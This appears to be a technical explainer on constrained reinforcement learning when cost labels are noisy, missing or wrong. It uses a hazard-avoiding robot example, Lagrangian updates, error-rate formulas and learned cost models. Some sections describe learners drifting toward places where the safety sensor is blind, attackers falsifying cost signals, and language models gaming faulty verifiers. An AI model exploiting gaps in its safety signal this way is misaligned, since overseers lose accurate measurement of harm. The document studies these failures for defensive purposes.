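# Safe Reinforcement Learning with Noisy or Wrong Cost Labels

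## How a constrained learner uses its cost signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action according to a rule called its policy. It receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that measures how unsafe the step was, and looks for the policy with the highest total reward among those whose total cost stays within a limit. Researchers have applied it to robots, vehicles, power systems and language models.

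The limit applies only to the estimated cost, which is the cost the learner observes or predicts, and not to the true cost that the designers meant to limit. If a robot's sensor misses half of its collisions, the recorded collision rate can meet the limit throughout training while the robot collides twice as often as the limit allows.

### The constrained problem

In one example task, a small robot must drive to a goal across a floor dotted with hazards, which are circles it can enter but should stay out of. A run lasts 1,000 steps. Each step inside a hazard counts as one contact and has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0, so a crossing that takes ten steps has a total cost of 10. The designers will accept an average of 25 contacts per run. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, uses the same run length, limit and 0/1 costs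 in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks they built to compare safe learning methods.

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

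$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over all the runs the policy could produce, which vary because both the policy and the environment involve chance. For the robot, $d=25$, or one contact every forty steps.

A limit on average cost still allows individual runs with very high costs. For example, nine runs with no contacts and one with 250 average 25 contacts per run, so the policy that produced them satisfies a budget of 25. Designers who need a stricter limit can cap the probability that a run's cost exceeds some level, cap the average cost over the worst runs, or set the budget to zero. Ray and colleagues list some of these options.

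The right value of $d$ also depends on how the costs are summed. Many papers discount future costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that makes a contact every forty steps has a discounted cost of about 2.5, while its undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps is 25, so a budget copied from one formula to the other would be wrong by a factor of ten.

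With a budget, the designer sets the safety requirement directly, and the learner finds the size of the penalty during training. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every contact, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

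### One training round

Most methods find that penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price per unit of cost. They replace the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi)-d\big)$$

and alternate between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price.

In each round, the current policy first drives the robot for 30,000 steps, or 30 complete runs. Ray and colleagues used this batch size for their simpler robots. The program records the reward and cost of every step, adds up the costs within each run, and averages the totals across runs. Suppose the average is 31 contacts per run.

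The program trains two estimators on the same data. One predicts total future reward, and the other, the cost critic, predicts the total future cost after an action in a given state. The program uses them to compute an "advantage" for each action the robot took, which is how much more reward or cost that action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state.

Next comes the comparison with the budget. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for an open-source library of safe learning algorithms, gives the usual update:

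$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J^C-d),\;0\big).$$

Here $\hat J^C$ is the estimated cost and $\eta$ is a small step size. If $\lambda=0.40$, $\eta=0.02$, the budget is 25 and the estimated cost is 31, the update raises the multiplier $\lambda$ to $0.40+0.02\times 6=0.52$.

The policy update then scores each action by its reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard has a reward advantage of 1.0 and a cost advantage of 2.2. With the old multiplier, it would score $1.0-0.40\times2.2=0.12$, and training would make it more likely. With the new multiplier, it scores $-0.14$, and training makes it less likely. (OmniSafe also divides the score by $1+\lambda$, which stops the updates from growing along with the multiplier.) The program collects a new batch with the changed policy, and the cycle repeats. Once the estimated cost drops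 below 25, the multiplier starts to fall, and training gradually starts to favor shortcuts again.

Implementations alternate between the same two steps but differ in which comes first. OmniSafe's code for PPO-Lagrangian, which adds this multiplier to a common policy-update algorithm called PPO, adjusts the multiplier before the policy. The library's tutorial describes the reverse order.

The loop is hard to get right even when every cost is exact. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight simulated tasks with the multiplier fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. Reward and cost were highly sensitive to the multiplier's value, and the best value varied by task. They also compared the update above with a PID controller, which reacts to the current overshoot and to rising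 cost as well as to the accumulated excess. Neither rule performed consistently better across tasks and budgets. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, PPO-Lagrangian kept cost close to the budget, but the constant adjustment of the multiplier made cost fluctuate too much to satisfy the constraint consistently.

Still, averaged over Ray and colleagues' 18 constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the excess over the cost budget to 2.6% of plain PPO's, though it earned only 24% of plain PPO's reward. The simulators computed costs directly, so the remaining excess did not come from bad labels. Some of the overshoot in any experiment with bad labels would therefore occur with perfect labels too.

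### Why an error in cost does more damage than an error in reward

Suppose the robot's true cost is 26 contacts per run, which is over budget, but an error of less than 8% puts the estimate at 24, which is under budget. The multiplier should rise, but the update lowers it, and the next policy update penalizes contacts less than before.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) contrast cost estimates with reward estimates in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the options correctly. For example, a learner that values two routes at 5 and 4, when their true values are 10 and 8, still picks the better route. But the learner has to compare its cost estimate with a fixed limit, and a small error can reverse the result of that comparison.

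Halving the rewards affects the learner differently from halving the recorded costs. If every reward is halved, a multiplier half as large leads to the same policy as before, and the update rule can still find it because the recorded costs are correct. If every recorded cost is halved, a multiplier twice as large would restore the old policy, but the update rule will not keep the multiplier at that value. Suppose the budget is 25 contacts. When the robot makes 25, only 12.5 are recorded, so the learner lowers the multiplier, and the robot can drift up to 50 real contacts before the recorded cost reaches the budget. Halving the budget too would fix this, but that requires knowing about the error.

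For a fixed policy, a small error in the estimated cost can move the ideal multiplier from one end of its range to the other. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier's objective is then linear, $\lambda(d-c)$, where $c$ is the policy's cost and $d$ is the budget. It is minimized at zero when $c$ is below $d$ and at the largest permitted value when $c$ is above $d$. With a budget of 25, for example, estimating a cost of 26 as 24 moves the exact minimizer from the largest permitted value to zero.

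Practical updates take small steps, so a persistent error in the cost estimate matters much more than a single bad reading. Suppose the number of contacts varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 30 runs then has a standard error of about 3.7, and a robot with a true cost of 26 will have an estimated cost below the limit of 25 in roughly four rounds out of ten. Those errors tend to cancel over many rounds. A sensor that misses two of every 26 contacts, however, lowers the estimate every time. The multiplier then settles only when the estimated cost reaches 25, which corresponds to a true cost of about 27.

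Whether reward estimates need only the right ranking depends on what they rank. If they rank whole policies correctly by total reward, the best policy within the budget is still the best one. If they only rank actions correctly within each state, the answer can change, because the learner must decide in which states a contact gains enough reward to justify the budget it uses. Reward errors can therefore reduce performance, but they don't affect the test against the budget.

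Relative accuracy matters for cost as well, because in each round the learner uses the total cost to set the multiplier and the differences in cost between actions to update the policy. A faulty sensor that adds 0.01 to the cost of every step does not change those differences, but it adds 10 to the total of every run, so the robot has to train down to 15 real contacts to meet its limit.

Methods get the total in different ways. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian uses the average cost it has just measured. Off-policy methods, which reuse old runs so that they need less new data, can use the cost critic's estimate for the comparison, but then the critic's errors affect the result. These errors include a tendency to underestimate cost, which *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes as a key factor in violations during training.

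### What a cost label records, and who supplies it

The robot's cost is binary and shows only whether the robot is in a hazard. Other costs are continuous. In the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, the cost is computed from the robot's speed. A continuous cost can show the learner how close it is to a limit or how far it has exceeded it, while a binary cost gives no warning until the limit is crossed. But designers often have only a binary cost available. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses one on the grounds that most practical applications lack a continuous cost function.

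Labels also differ in how many steps they cover. A label on a single step identifies exactly where the robot went wrong. If a person marks a ten-second clip unsafe, the learner still has to work out which steps were responsible. With a label on a whole run, any of 1,000 steps could be responsible. A whole-run label is still enough for some purposes. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) constrains only whether a run ever becomes unsafe, so the learner makes a yes-or-no classification instead of predicting a sum of future costs, and there is no budget to tune. However, this constraint treats one contact the same as two hundred.

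In a simulator, the program computes the cost from the positions of the robot and the hazards. Outside a simulator, the cost may come from a bumper switch, a floor sensor or a person reviewing video. It may also come from a cost model, a function trained on earlier labels to predict the cost of new behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), nobody supplies the cost function or the budget, so the learner has to infer both.

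### The ways a cost can be wrong

Zero-mean noise is centered on the true value. If the robot's cost were its depth inside a hazard, a noisy position sensor would read too deep about as often as too shallow. Errors in a binary label cannot balance this way on any single step, because a wrong label is always too high when the true cost is 0 and too low when it is 1.

Two rates describe the errors in binary labels. The miss rate, $m$, is the share of unsafe steps labelled safe, as when the robot rolls into a hazard and a dirty floor sensor records 0. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of safe steps labelled unsafe, as when a shadow on clear floor triggers the same sensor. Misses and false alarms can cancel in a run's total cost and still mislead the policy about particular places. The learner treats a hazard that the sensor never registers as open floor, so the robot will drive through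 it to reach a reward.

A cost label is ambiguous when there is no settled correct answer. For example, if a robot stops with one wheel over the edge of a hazard, one reviewer may mark the step unsafe and another may mark it safe. Adding reviewers shows how much they disagree, but to resolve the disagreement, someone has to define what counts as "inside" the hazard.

A misspecified cost function measures the wrong quantity, even if every label is correct. For example, Safety Gym's easier constrained goal task includes a vase but assigns no cost to hitting it. If the owner cares about the vase, the robot could break it without any error in the recorded costs. Ray and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that if designers can get a cost function wrong, constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that people can teach cost functions by example, and that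 a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward function would. They offered the claim about transfer as a conjecture, and even if it is right, a constraint protects only against what the cost function measures.

Corruption is the broadest category. It covers any change to the cost feedback, random or deliberate, and assumes only a limit on the size of the change. For example, someone with access to the robot's log might delete up to five contacts from each run, choosing the five whose loss does the most damage. An analysis that allows for this also covers a sensor that loses five contacts per run by accident, but it usually leads to more caution than accidental losses require.

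Much work on "robust" safe reinforcement learning deals with errors in the agent's observations or its model of the environment, rather than in the cost labels. For instance, a camera may misplace the robot, or the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) and *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023), for example, guard against the worst plausible transition probabilities but take the cost function as given.

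## Calculating what label errors do to the safety limit

If a cost sensor makes errors at a steady rate, a designer can calculate how many real contacts the robot will make when its recorded cost meets the budget. The example task has $T=1{,}000$ steps and a budget of $d=25$ contacts. For now, the calculation assumes that the sensor's miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ are the same everywhere on the floor.

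### The formula for uniform error rates

If the robot makes $C$ real contacts in a run, the sensor records $(1-m)C$ of them on average. The other $T-C$ steps are safe, and the sensor adds $f(T-C)$ contacts that never happened. The estimated cost is the sum of the two:

$$\hat C=(1-m)\,C+f\,(T-C)=fT+(1-f-m)\,C .$$

A learner that exactly meets its budget has $\hat C=d$, so its true cost is

$$C=\frac{d-fT}{1-f-m}.$$

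Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the same equation for medical tests, where it links the share of people who test positive to the share who have the disease. (Epidemiologists then invert it to correct their surveys.)

With a miss rate of 20% and no false alarms, the robot makes $25/0.8 = 31.25$ real contacts per run. With no misses and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it makes $15/0.99 \approx 15.2$.

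| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Real contacts when the sensor records 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 20% | 0 | 31.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.5% | about 25 |
| 20% | 1% | 19.0 |
| 0 | 1% | 15.2 |
| 0 | 2% | 5.1 |
| 0 | 3% | impossible: a run without contacts records 30 |

As long as $f+m$ is below 1, keeping $\hat C$ under 25 is the same as keeping $C$ under the number in the last column. So the learner still solves the original problem, but with a different budget from the one the designer set.

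The multiplier gives a rough estimate of how this changes the reward. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) derives a bound that also covers changes to the budget. Relaxing the budget raises the best achievable reward by at most the size of the change times the optimal multiplier. By the same inequality, tightening the budget lowers it by at least that much. If the multiplier is 0.5, the misses in the second row of the table raise the robot's reward by at most 3.1, and the 1% false-alarm rate lowers it by at least 4.9.

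The formula requires equal error rates everywhere, but the errors can still come in bursts. A sensor that jams for fifty steps at a time has the same average effect as one that fails on scattered steps, although the recorded totals will vary more from run to run.

### Why false alarms matter so much when violations are rare

A robot that makes 25 contacts in 1,000 steps has 975 safe steps, so the sensor has 39 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to miss a contact. On average, a 1% false-alarm rate adds 9.75 contacts to the recorded total, while a 1% miss rate removes 0.25.

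The same imbalance affects what a recorded contact means. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. For a robot that is unsafe on a share $p$ of its steps, it is

$$\frac{(1-m)\,p}{(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)} .$$

With $f=0.01$ and no misses, a robot at its recorded budget makes 15.2 real contacts, and about 61% of its recorded contacts are real. If training then reduces real contacts to 5, only a third of the recorded contacts are real. With the same sensor, a recorded contact is therefore less likely to be real as the robot becomes safer.

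Edwards and colleagues' worked example has the same problem. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. After allowing for the test's error rates, they estimate that 2.4% of the women had HIV, which would make more than half of the positive results false. But they based the false-alarm rate on a single wrong result among 32 uninfected people, and the 2.4% estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. A designer who wants to know whether a sensor's false-alarm rate is 0.5% or 2% needs to test it on far more than 32 safe steps.

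Misses and false alarms cancel when $f(T-d)=md$, which gives

$$f=\frac{md}{T-d}=\frac{0.2\times 25}{975}\approx 0.5\%$$

for a miss rate of 20%. But they cancel only when the robot makes 25 contacts. At 50 real contacts, the same sensor records about 45, and at 10 it records about 13. The balance is also fragile. If dust on the floor doubles the false-alarm rate to 1%, the robot has to train down to 19 real contacts, and if someone cleans the floor and the false alarms stop, it can go up to 31.

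### When no policy can meet the budget

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, even a parked robot that touches nothing records 30 contacts per run, so every policy is over budget and the multiplier grows without limit. With the step size of 0.02 used earlier, an overshoot of at least 5 raises the multiplier by at least 0.1 per round, or by 10 over a hundred rounds. OmniSafe divides the policy's score by $1+\lambda$, so by then the reward has at most a tenth of the weight of the cost, and the robot learns little except how to avoid setting off the sensor. Someone reading the training log would see a cost stuck near 30 and almost no reward, which could also mean that the task is too hard.

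This happens whenever $f$ is above $d/T$, which is 2.5% here. If the runs were ten times longer with the same budget, the threshold would be 0.25%. With a budget of zero, any false alarms make the problem infeasible. Misses alone would leave a zero budget unchanged unless the sensor missed every contact, because a robot that makes real contacts would still record some of them. The learner would need more runs to notice them, however.

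Convergence proofs usually exclude this case by assumption. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) models each observed cost as the true cost plus noise and assumes that some policy is strictly under budget. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) makes the same assumption, called the Slater condition, and uses it to prove an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. It calls the condition mild because designers usually know of a safe policy. With false alarms, however, that policy must also be under budget in recorded cost.

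The standard form of that bound is the most reward any policy could gain over the safe one, divided by the safe policy's margin under the budget. Suppose the parked robot earns nothing and no policy earns more than 20. With a perfect sensor, the margin is 25 and the multiplier never needs to exceed 0.8. A false-alarm rate of 2% cuts the margin to 5 and raises the bound to 4. At 2.4%, the margin is 1 and the bound is 20. Some algorithms, such as the one in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), restrict the multiplier to a preset range. A cap would stop the growth, but the learner would then train with a fixed penalty, which the budget was meant to replace.

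Training on rewards alone has no such threshold. Researchers have studied this closely for language models that learn from a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the marking errors are random, their effect on the direction of learning depends only on $J=1-f-m$, the same factor that multiplies $C$ in the formula above. If $J$ is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that the constant term drops out because training compares each answer with the average for its group, so a constant added to every reward cancels out.

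In one experiment in the survey, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed with 30% flipped, so the theory is too optimistic in places. A cost sensor with 40% of its labels flipped would record 400 contacts in 1,000 steps for a parked robot. These false contacts would all count against the budget, because no group average is subtracted before the comparison.

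### When zero-mean noise averages out

Suppose the cost is now the robot's depth inside a hazard, with a budget of 25 per run, and each reading has independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in a run's total then has a standard deviation of about 16. Averaging over 30 runs reduces this to about 2.9, and the noise doesn't change the expected total. A limit on expected cost is therefore fairly safe from this kind of noise, given enough data.

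This result holds only if the program uses the raw readings. If it replaces negative depths with zero, it removes the low errors on open floor but keeps the high ones. Each step then adds 0.2 to the recorded cost on average, so a robot that never enters a hazard ends up with a recorded cost of about 200.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose the program labels a step unsafe when the measured position is inside a hazard, and the position error has a standard deviation of 5 cm. A robot 5 cm outside the edge triggers a false alarm 16% of the time, and a robot 5 cm inside is missed just as often. But a robot trained to avoid hazards spends much more time just outside them than just inside. If it spends 200 steps 5 cm outside the edge and 20 steps 5 cm inside, the program records about 32 false alarms and misses about 3 unsafe steps. The noise makes the safety budget infeasible even though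 it is symmetric.

Label noise also causes problems for limits on the worst step. If a robot drives at a steady 1.0 m/s and its speed readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the highest of 1,000 readings will average about 1.32 m/s, and longer runs push it higher. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) avoids this by averaging the readings for each state before comparing them with the limit. It also subtracts a confidence term, so every state starts out as permitted and the learner rules it out only when the data clearly show that it is unsafe. The learner therefore has to visit unsafe states several times to identify them.

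Small batches are a problem even for a limit on expected cost. With the standard deviation of 20 contacts per run assumed earlier, a batch of one run typically moves the multiplier by 0.4, and a batch of 30 by 0.07. The shortcut in the earlier example becomes unattractive once the multiplier passes 0.45, so with one run per batch, training could keep switching between encouraging and discouraging it. The multiplier also cannot fall below zero, so when it is at zero, a low reading has no effect but a high one still raises it.

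Whether the swings matter depends on how the designer counts violations. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes measures that let episodes under budget offset those over budget from measures that count only the excess. If the robot's expected cost alternates between 15 and 35, the total violation is zero under the first kind of measure and 10 contacts for every two episodes under the second.

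Zero-mean noise also stops cancelling when someone uses the noisy measurements to choose a policy. Suppose a designer trains five policies, each with a true cost of 28, and measures each over 30 runs with a standard error of 3.7. The lowest of the five measurements will average about 23.7, which looks safely under budget. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the short proof, which uses Jensen's inequality. The lowest estimate is never above the estimate for any particular policy, so

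$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat C_i\big]\le \min_i C_i ,$$

and the chosen policy's true cost is at least the right-hand side.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes an overly favorable estimate of the chosen option from a choice that is worse than the best available option. Someone who only wants the best option can ignore the first error, but it matters under a safety budget because even the safest of the five policies is over the limit.

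An acceptance test has the same bias even with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change whose true effect is one standard error below zero. If the change passes the test, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. Similarly, if a robot policy with a true cost of 28.7 passes, its measured cost will be about 23 on average. Measuring the accepted policy again on fresh runs would reveal the error.

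More data removes all these selection effects if the noise has a mean of zero, but it does not correct for flipped labels. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, tested this on CartPole, a simulated balancing task in which they randomly replaced some rewards of +1 with −1. Agents that only averaged the noisy rewards generally failed to find the best policy.

### When the error rate depends on where the agent goes

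The calculations so far assume that the sensor is equally reliable across the floor. Suppose the robot can take two routes. Route A has a true cost of 20 contacts per run, and the sensor misses 5% of them, so it records 19. Route B has a higher reward and a true cost of 40, but half of those contacts happen on a worn patch where the sensor records nothing, so it records 20. Both recorded costs are under the budget of 25, so the learner picks B for its higher reward, and the robot exceeds the budget by 15 contacts per run.

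The multiplier offers little protection against switching from A to B. Correct labels would count 20 more contacts for B than for A and add $20\lambda$ to the learner's penalty, but these labels add only $\lambda$.

An audit of the sensor can easily fail to predict this. Suppose reviewers check the unsafe steps from early training, when only one run in 39 took route B. Then 95% of the unsafe steps they check come from A, and the pooled miss rate is

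$$0.95\times 5\%+0.05\times 50\%=7.25\% .$$

With this miss rate, the formula predicts a true cost of at most $25/0.9275$, or about 27. The reviewers measured the miss rate correctly for the policy they had, but training then moved the robot to a route with a miss rate of 50%.

This was not bad luck. If the robot spends $N_i$ steps in place $i$ and $C_i$ of them are unsafe, its estimated cost is

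$$\hat C=\sum_i\big[f_iN_i+(1-f_i-m_i)\,C_i\big].$$

With no false alarms, a contact in place $i$ uses only $1-m_i$ units of the budget on average. A contact on route B uses half a unit, and where the sensor misses 95% of contacts, twenty contacts use as much of the budget as one that is always recorded. A learner maximizing reward per unit of recorded cost will therefore tend to shift its contacts to the places where the sensor has the highest miss rate. False alarms have the opposite effect because they use up the budget even when the robot is safe, which gives the learner a reason to avoid places where they are frequent. Both shifts lower the recorded cost relative to the true cost.

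### What researchers have proved and observed about this selection

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves several results about the same effect in rewards. Its measure is regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. The results also apply to the policy update, because at a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the learner maximizes $r-\lambda c$, and every missed contact inflates that score by $\lambda$.

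They first show that no agent can guarantee low regret without some assumption about the errors. Any set of observed rewards could come from a world where the observations are accurate, or from one where the true rewards are reversed and corruption hides it. An agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. No agent's worst-case regret can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

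The second result is closer to the two routes. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states have wrong rewards, that high rewards are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, they construct cases where an agent that maximizes observed reward has an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the largest possible reward. If 100 states might be corrupt, the agent loses 99% of the achievable reward, even though at most two of them are. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize true reward does equally badly, because after exploring it settles on whichever state looks best given the evidence, and in these cases that state is corrupt.

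This is a worst case, and randomly placed errors would rarely fall on the one state the agent prefers. To show how much of the damage comes from seeking the maximum observed reward, Everitt and colleagues change only that part of the agent. Their alternative agent picks at random among all states with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06.

They explain the failure by noting that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the sensor is broken there, every visit gives the same wrong reading. The robot could drive route B another thousand times and still get the figure of 20. Labels from another source can reveal the error, for example when a person judges route B from the lab.

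Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, reach a similar conclusion about training. They study an agent that minimizes cost rather than keeping it within a budget, and an attacker who always gives the same false cost to a given state and action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges, but to the solution of the falsified problem. Under some conditions, the attacker can make the agent learn any policy by changing the costs in only some of the states. Huang and Zhu also find that if the falsifications are small enough, the attacker can never get the policy they want, so a slightly uneven sensor need not change the robot's route.

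The best-controlled experiment is again about language models and rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) took a perfect checker for arithmetic problems, added specific kinds of error, and trained models with it. Approving a wrong answer corresponds to a miss, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm. When the checker rejected correct answers written in one particular format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it approved answers that were close but wrong, the share of wrong answers it approved rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it approved anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

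The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with a very low initial rate of wrong approvals could still cause a total collapse. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much it gained by doing so. In the route example, a pooled miss rate doesn't measure the corresponding quantities, which are how often the robot already takes route B and how much more reward it gets for doing so.

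Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. They suspect that audits on fixed sets of outputs understate how often a model in training finds wrong answers that the verifier accepts, but note that nobody has yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

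## Learning a cost function from human judgements

When no sensor can measure the harm, designers can show people recordings of the robot, ask which behaviour was unsafe, and train a cost model on the answers. The rest of the training loop stays the same. Few people will judge thousands of steps one at a time, so reviewers often label whole runs or long segments. The cost model can then assign high costs to the wrong steps, even if every label is correct.

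### How long segments make safe steps look unsafe

Suppose a reviewer watches the robot in segments of ten steps and marks a segment unsafe if the robot touches a hazard at any point. The robot takes ten steps to cross a hazard, and the segment boundaries fall at random. The last step before the hazard is safe, but it gets an unsafe label nine times out of ten because it is in the same segment as the first contact. A safe step $j \le 10$ steps away from the crossing gets an unsafe label with probability $1-j/10$.

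A cost model that follows the majority of the labels will therefore mark the four steps before and the four steps after each crossing as unsafe, so each crossing will count as 18 contacts instead of 10. With a budget of 25, the robot can make only about 14 real contacts per run. With segments of 100 steps, each crossing counts as 108 contacts, so the robot can make only about one crossing every four runs.

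These figures assume that the robot is near a hazard only when it is about to cross it or has just done so. If it also drives past without entering, those visits produce safe labels for the same places, and the error shrinks. Labelling whole runs produces few safe labels early in training. If the robot averages two or three crossings per run, very few runs have none, so almost every place on the floor gets mostly unsafe labels.

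### Giving each step its segment's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a training method based on segment labels. In each round, the robot drives, an evaluator labels the segments of selected runs, the program retrains the cost model, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the predicted costs. The designer has to supply the budget, and the method assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe.

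The natural way to train the cost model is to have it predict the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its predicted probability of safety is the product $\prod_t p_t$, and training adjusts the model to make the reviewer's labels as likely as possible. This method fails on long segments because the product becomes tiny. If an untrained model gives every step a probability of 0.5, the product for a 1,000-step segment is about $10^{-301}$. When Chirra and colleagues tried it, the gradients used to adjust the model quickly vanished or exploded.

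They used a simpler loss instead:

$$L=-\sum_t\big[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reviewer labelled the segment safe and 0 otherwise. Every step inherits the label of its segment, and the model learns to classify single steps. In effect, the loss treats an unsafe segment as if all its steps were unsafe. That is a stronger claim than the reviewer made, so the new loss is never smaller than the original one.

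If a state and action appear $n_s$ times in segments labelled safe and $n_u$ times in segments labelled unsafe, the loss is smallest at

$$p=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_u}.$$

The cost model assigns a cost of 1 when most of the labels were unsafe ($p < 1/2$) and 0 otherwise.

Chirra and colleagues prove that this rule never underestimates cost if the labels are correct. An unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so it never appears in a segment labelled safe. It therefore has $n_s=0$ and $p=0$, and the model correctly assigns it a cost of 1. The only possible error is to mark a safe step unsafe. The estimated cost therefore exceeds the true cost by the expected number of visits to safe steps that have mostly unsafe labels. Any policy that meets the budget in estimated cost also meets it in true cost. The error is guaranteed to be zero only when each segment is a single step.

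The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that reviewers have seen every state and action. If nobody has labelled a hazard, $p$ is undefined there, and the neural network used in place of the formula has to extrapolate from similar states. The proof also describes the exact minimum of the loss, which a network only approximates.

### What wrong labels do to the majority rule

Chirra and colleagues generated their labels from the simulators' true costs, and they acknowledge that people's labels would be noisier. The majority rule makes it fairly easy to calculate the effect of errors. Let $u$ be the share of a state's appearances that are in truly unsafe segments, and let the reviewer's miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ now apply to segments. The share of unsafe labels for that state is

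$$u(1-m)+(1-u)f .$$

A model trained on correct labels would mark a safe state with $u=0.6$ as unsafe. If the reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and no false alarms, only 48% of the state's labels are unsafe, so the reviewer's misses prevent the model's mistake and it marks the state safe. Adding a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the share to 52%, and the model marks the state unsafe again.

For an unsafe state, $u=1$, so the share of unsafe labels is $1-m$. The model still marks the state unsafe as long as the reviewer misses fewer than half of the segments that contain it.

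The majority rule therefore handles uniform errors much better than a direct count of sensor readings. With the direct count, a 20% miss rate loosened the budget and a 3% false-alarm rate made the budget impossible to meet. With enough labels per state, neither rate would change the majority label for a hazard or for open floor far from one.

Concentrated errors are more dangerous. Suppose the camera angle partly hides one hazard, and the reviewer misses 60% of the contacts there. A direct count would still record 40% of them, but the majority rule would give that hazard a cost of zero, so the learned cost would not limit how often the robot crosses it.

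Chirra and colleagues hypothesized that training corrects underestimates of cost more readily than overestimates. If the cost model marks a safe area as unsafe, the robot avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. But if the model marks an unsafe area as safe, the robot goes there and the evaluator can label it. They proposed this to help explain why policies became too cautious when the program kept only about two rounds of past labels.

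The correction works only if the new labels are right, so it would not help with the partly hidden hazard. RLSF also sends a run to the evaluator only if the run contains enough states that no labelled run has visited. This reduces the number of labels needed, but familiar areas are rarely labelled again.

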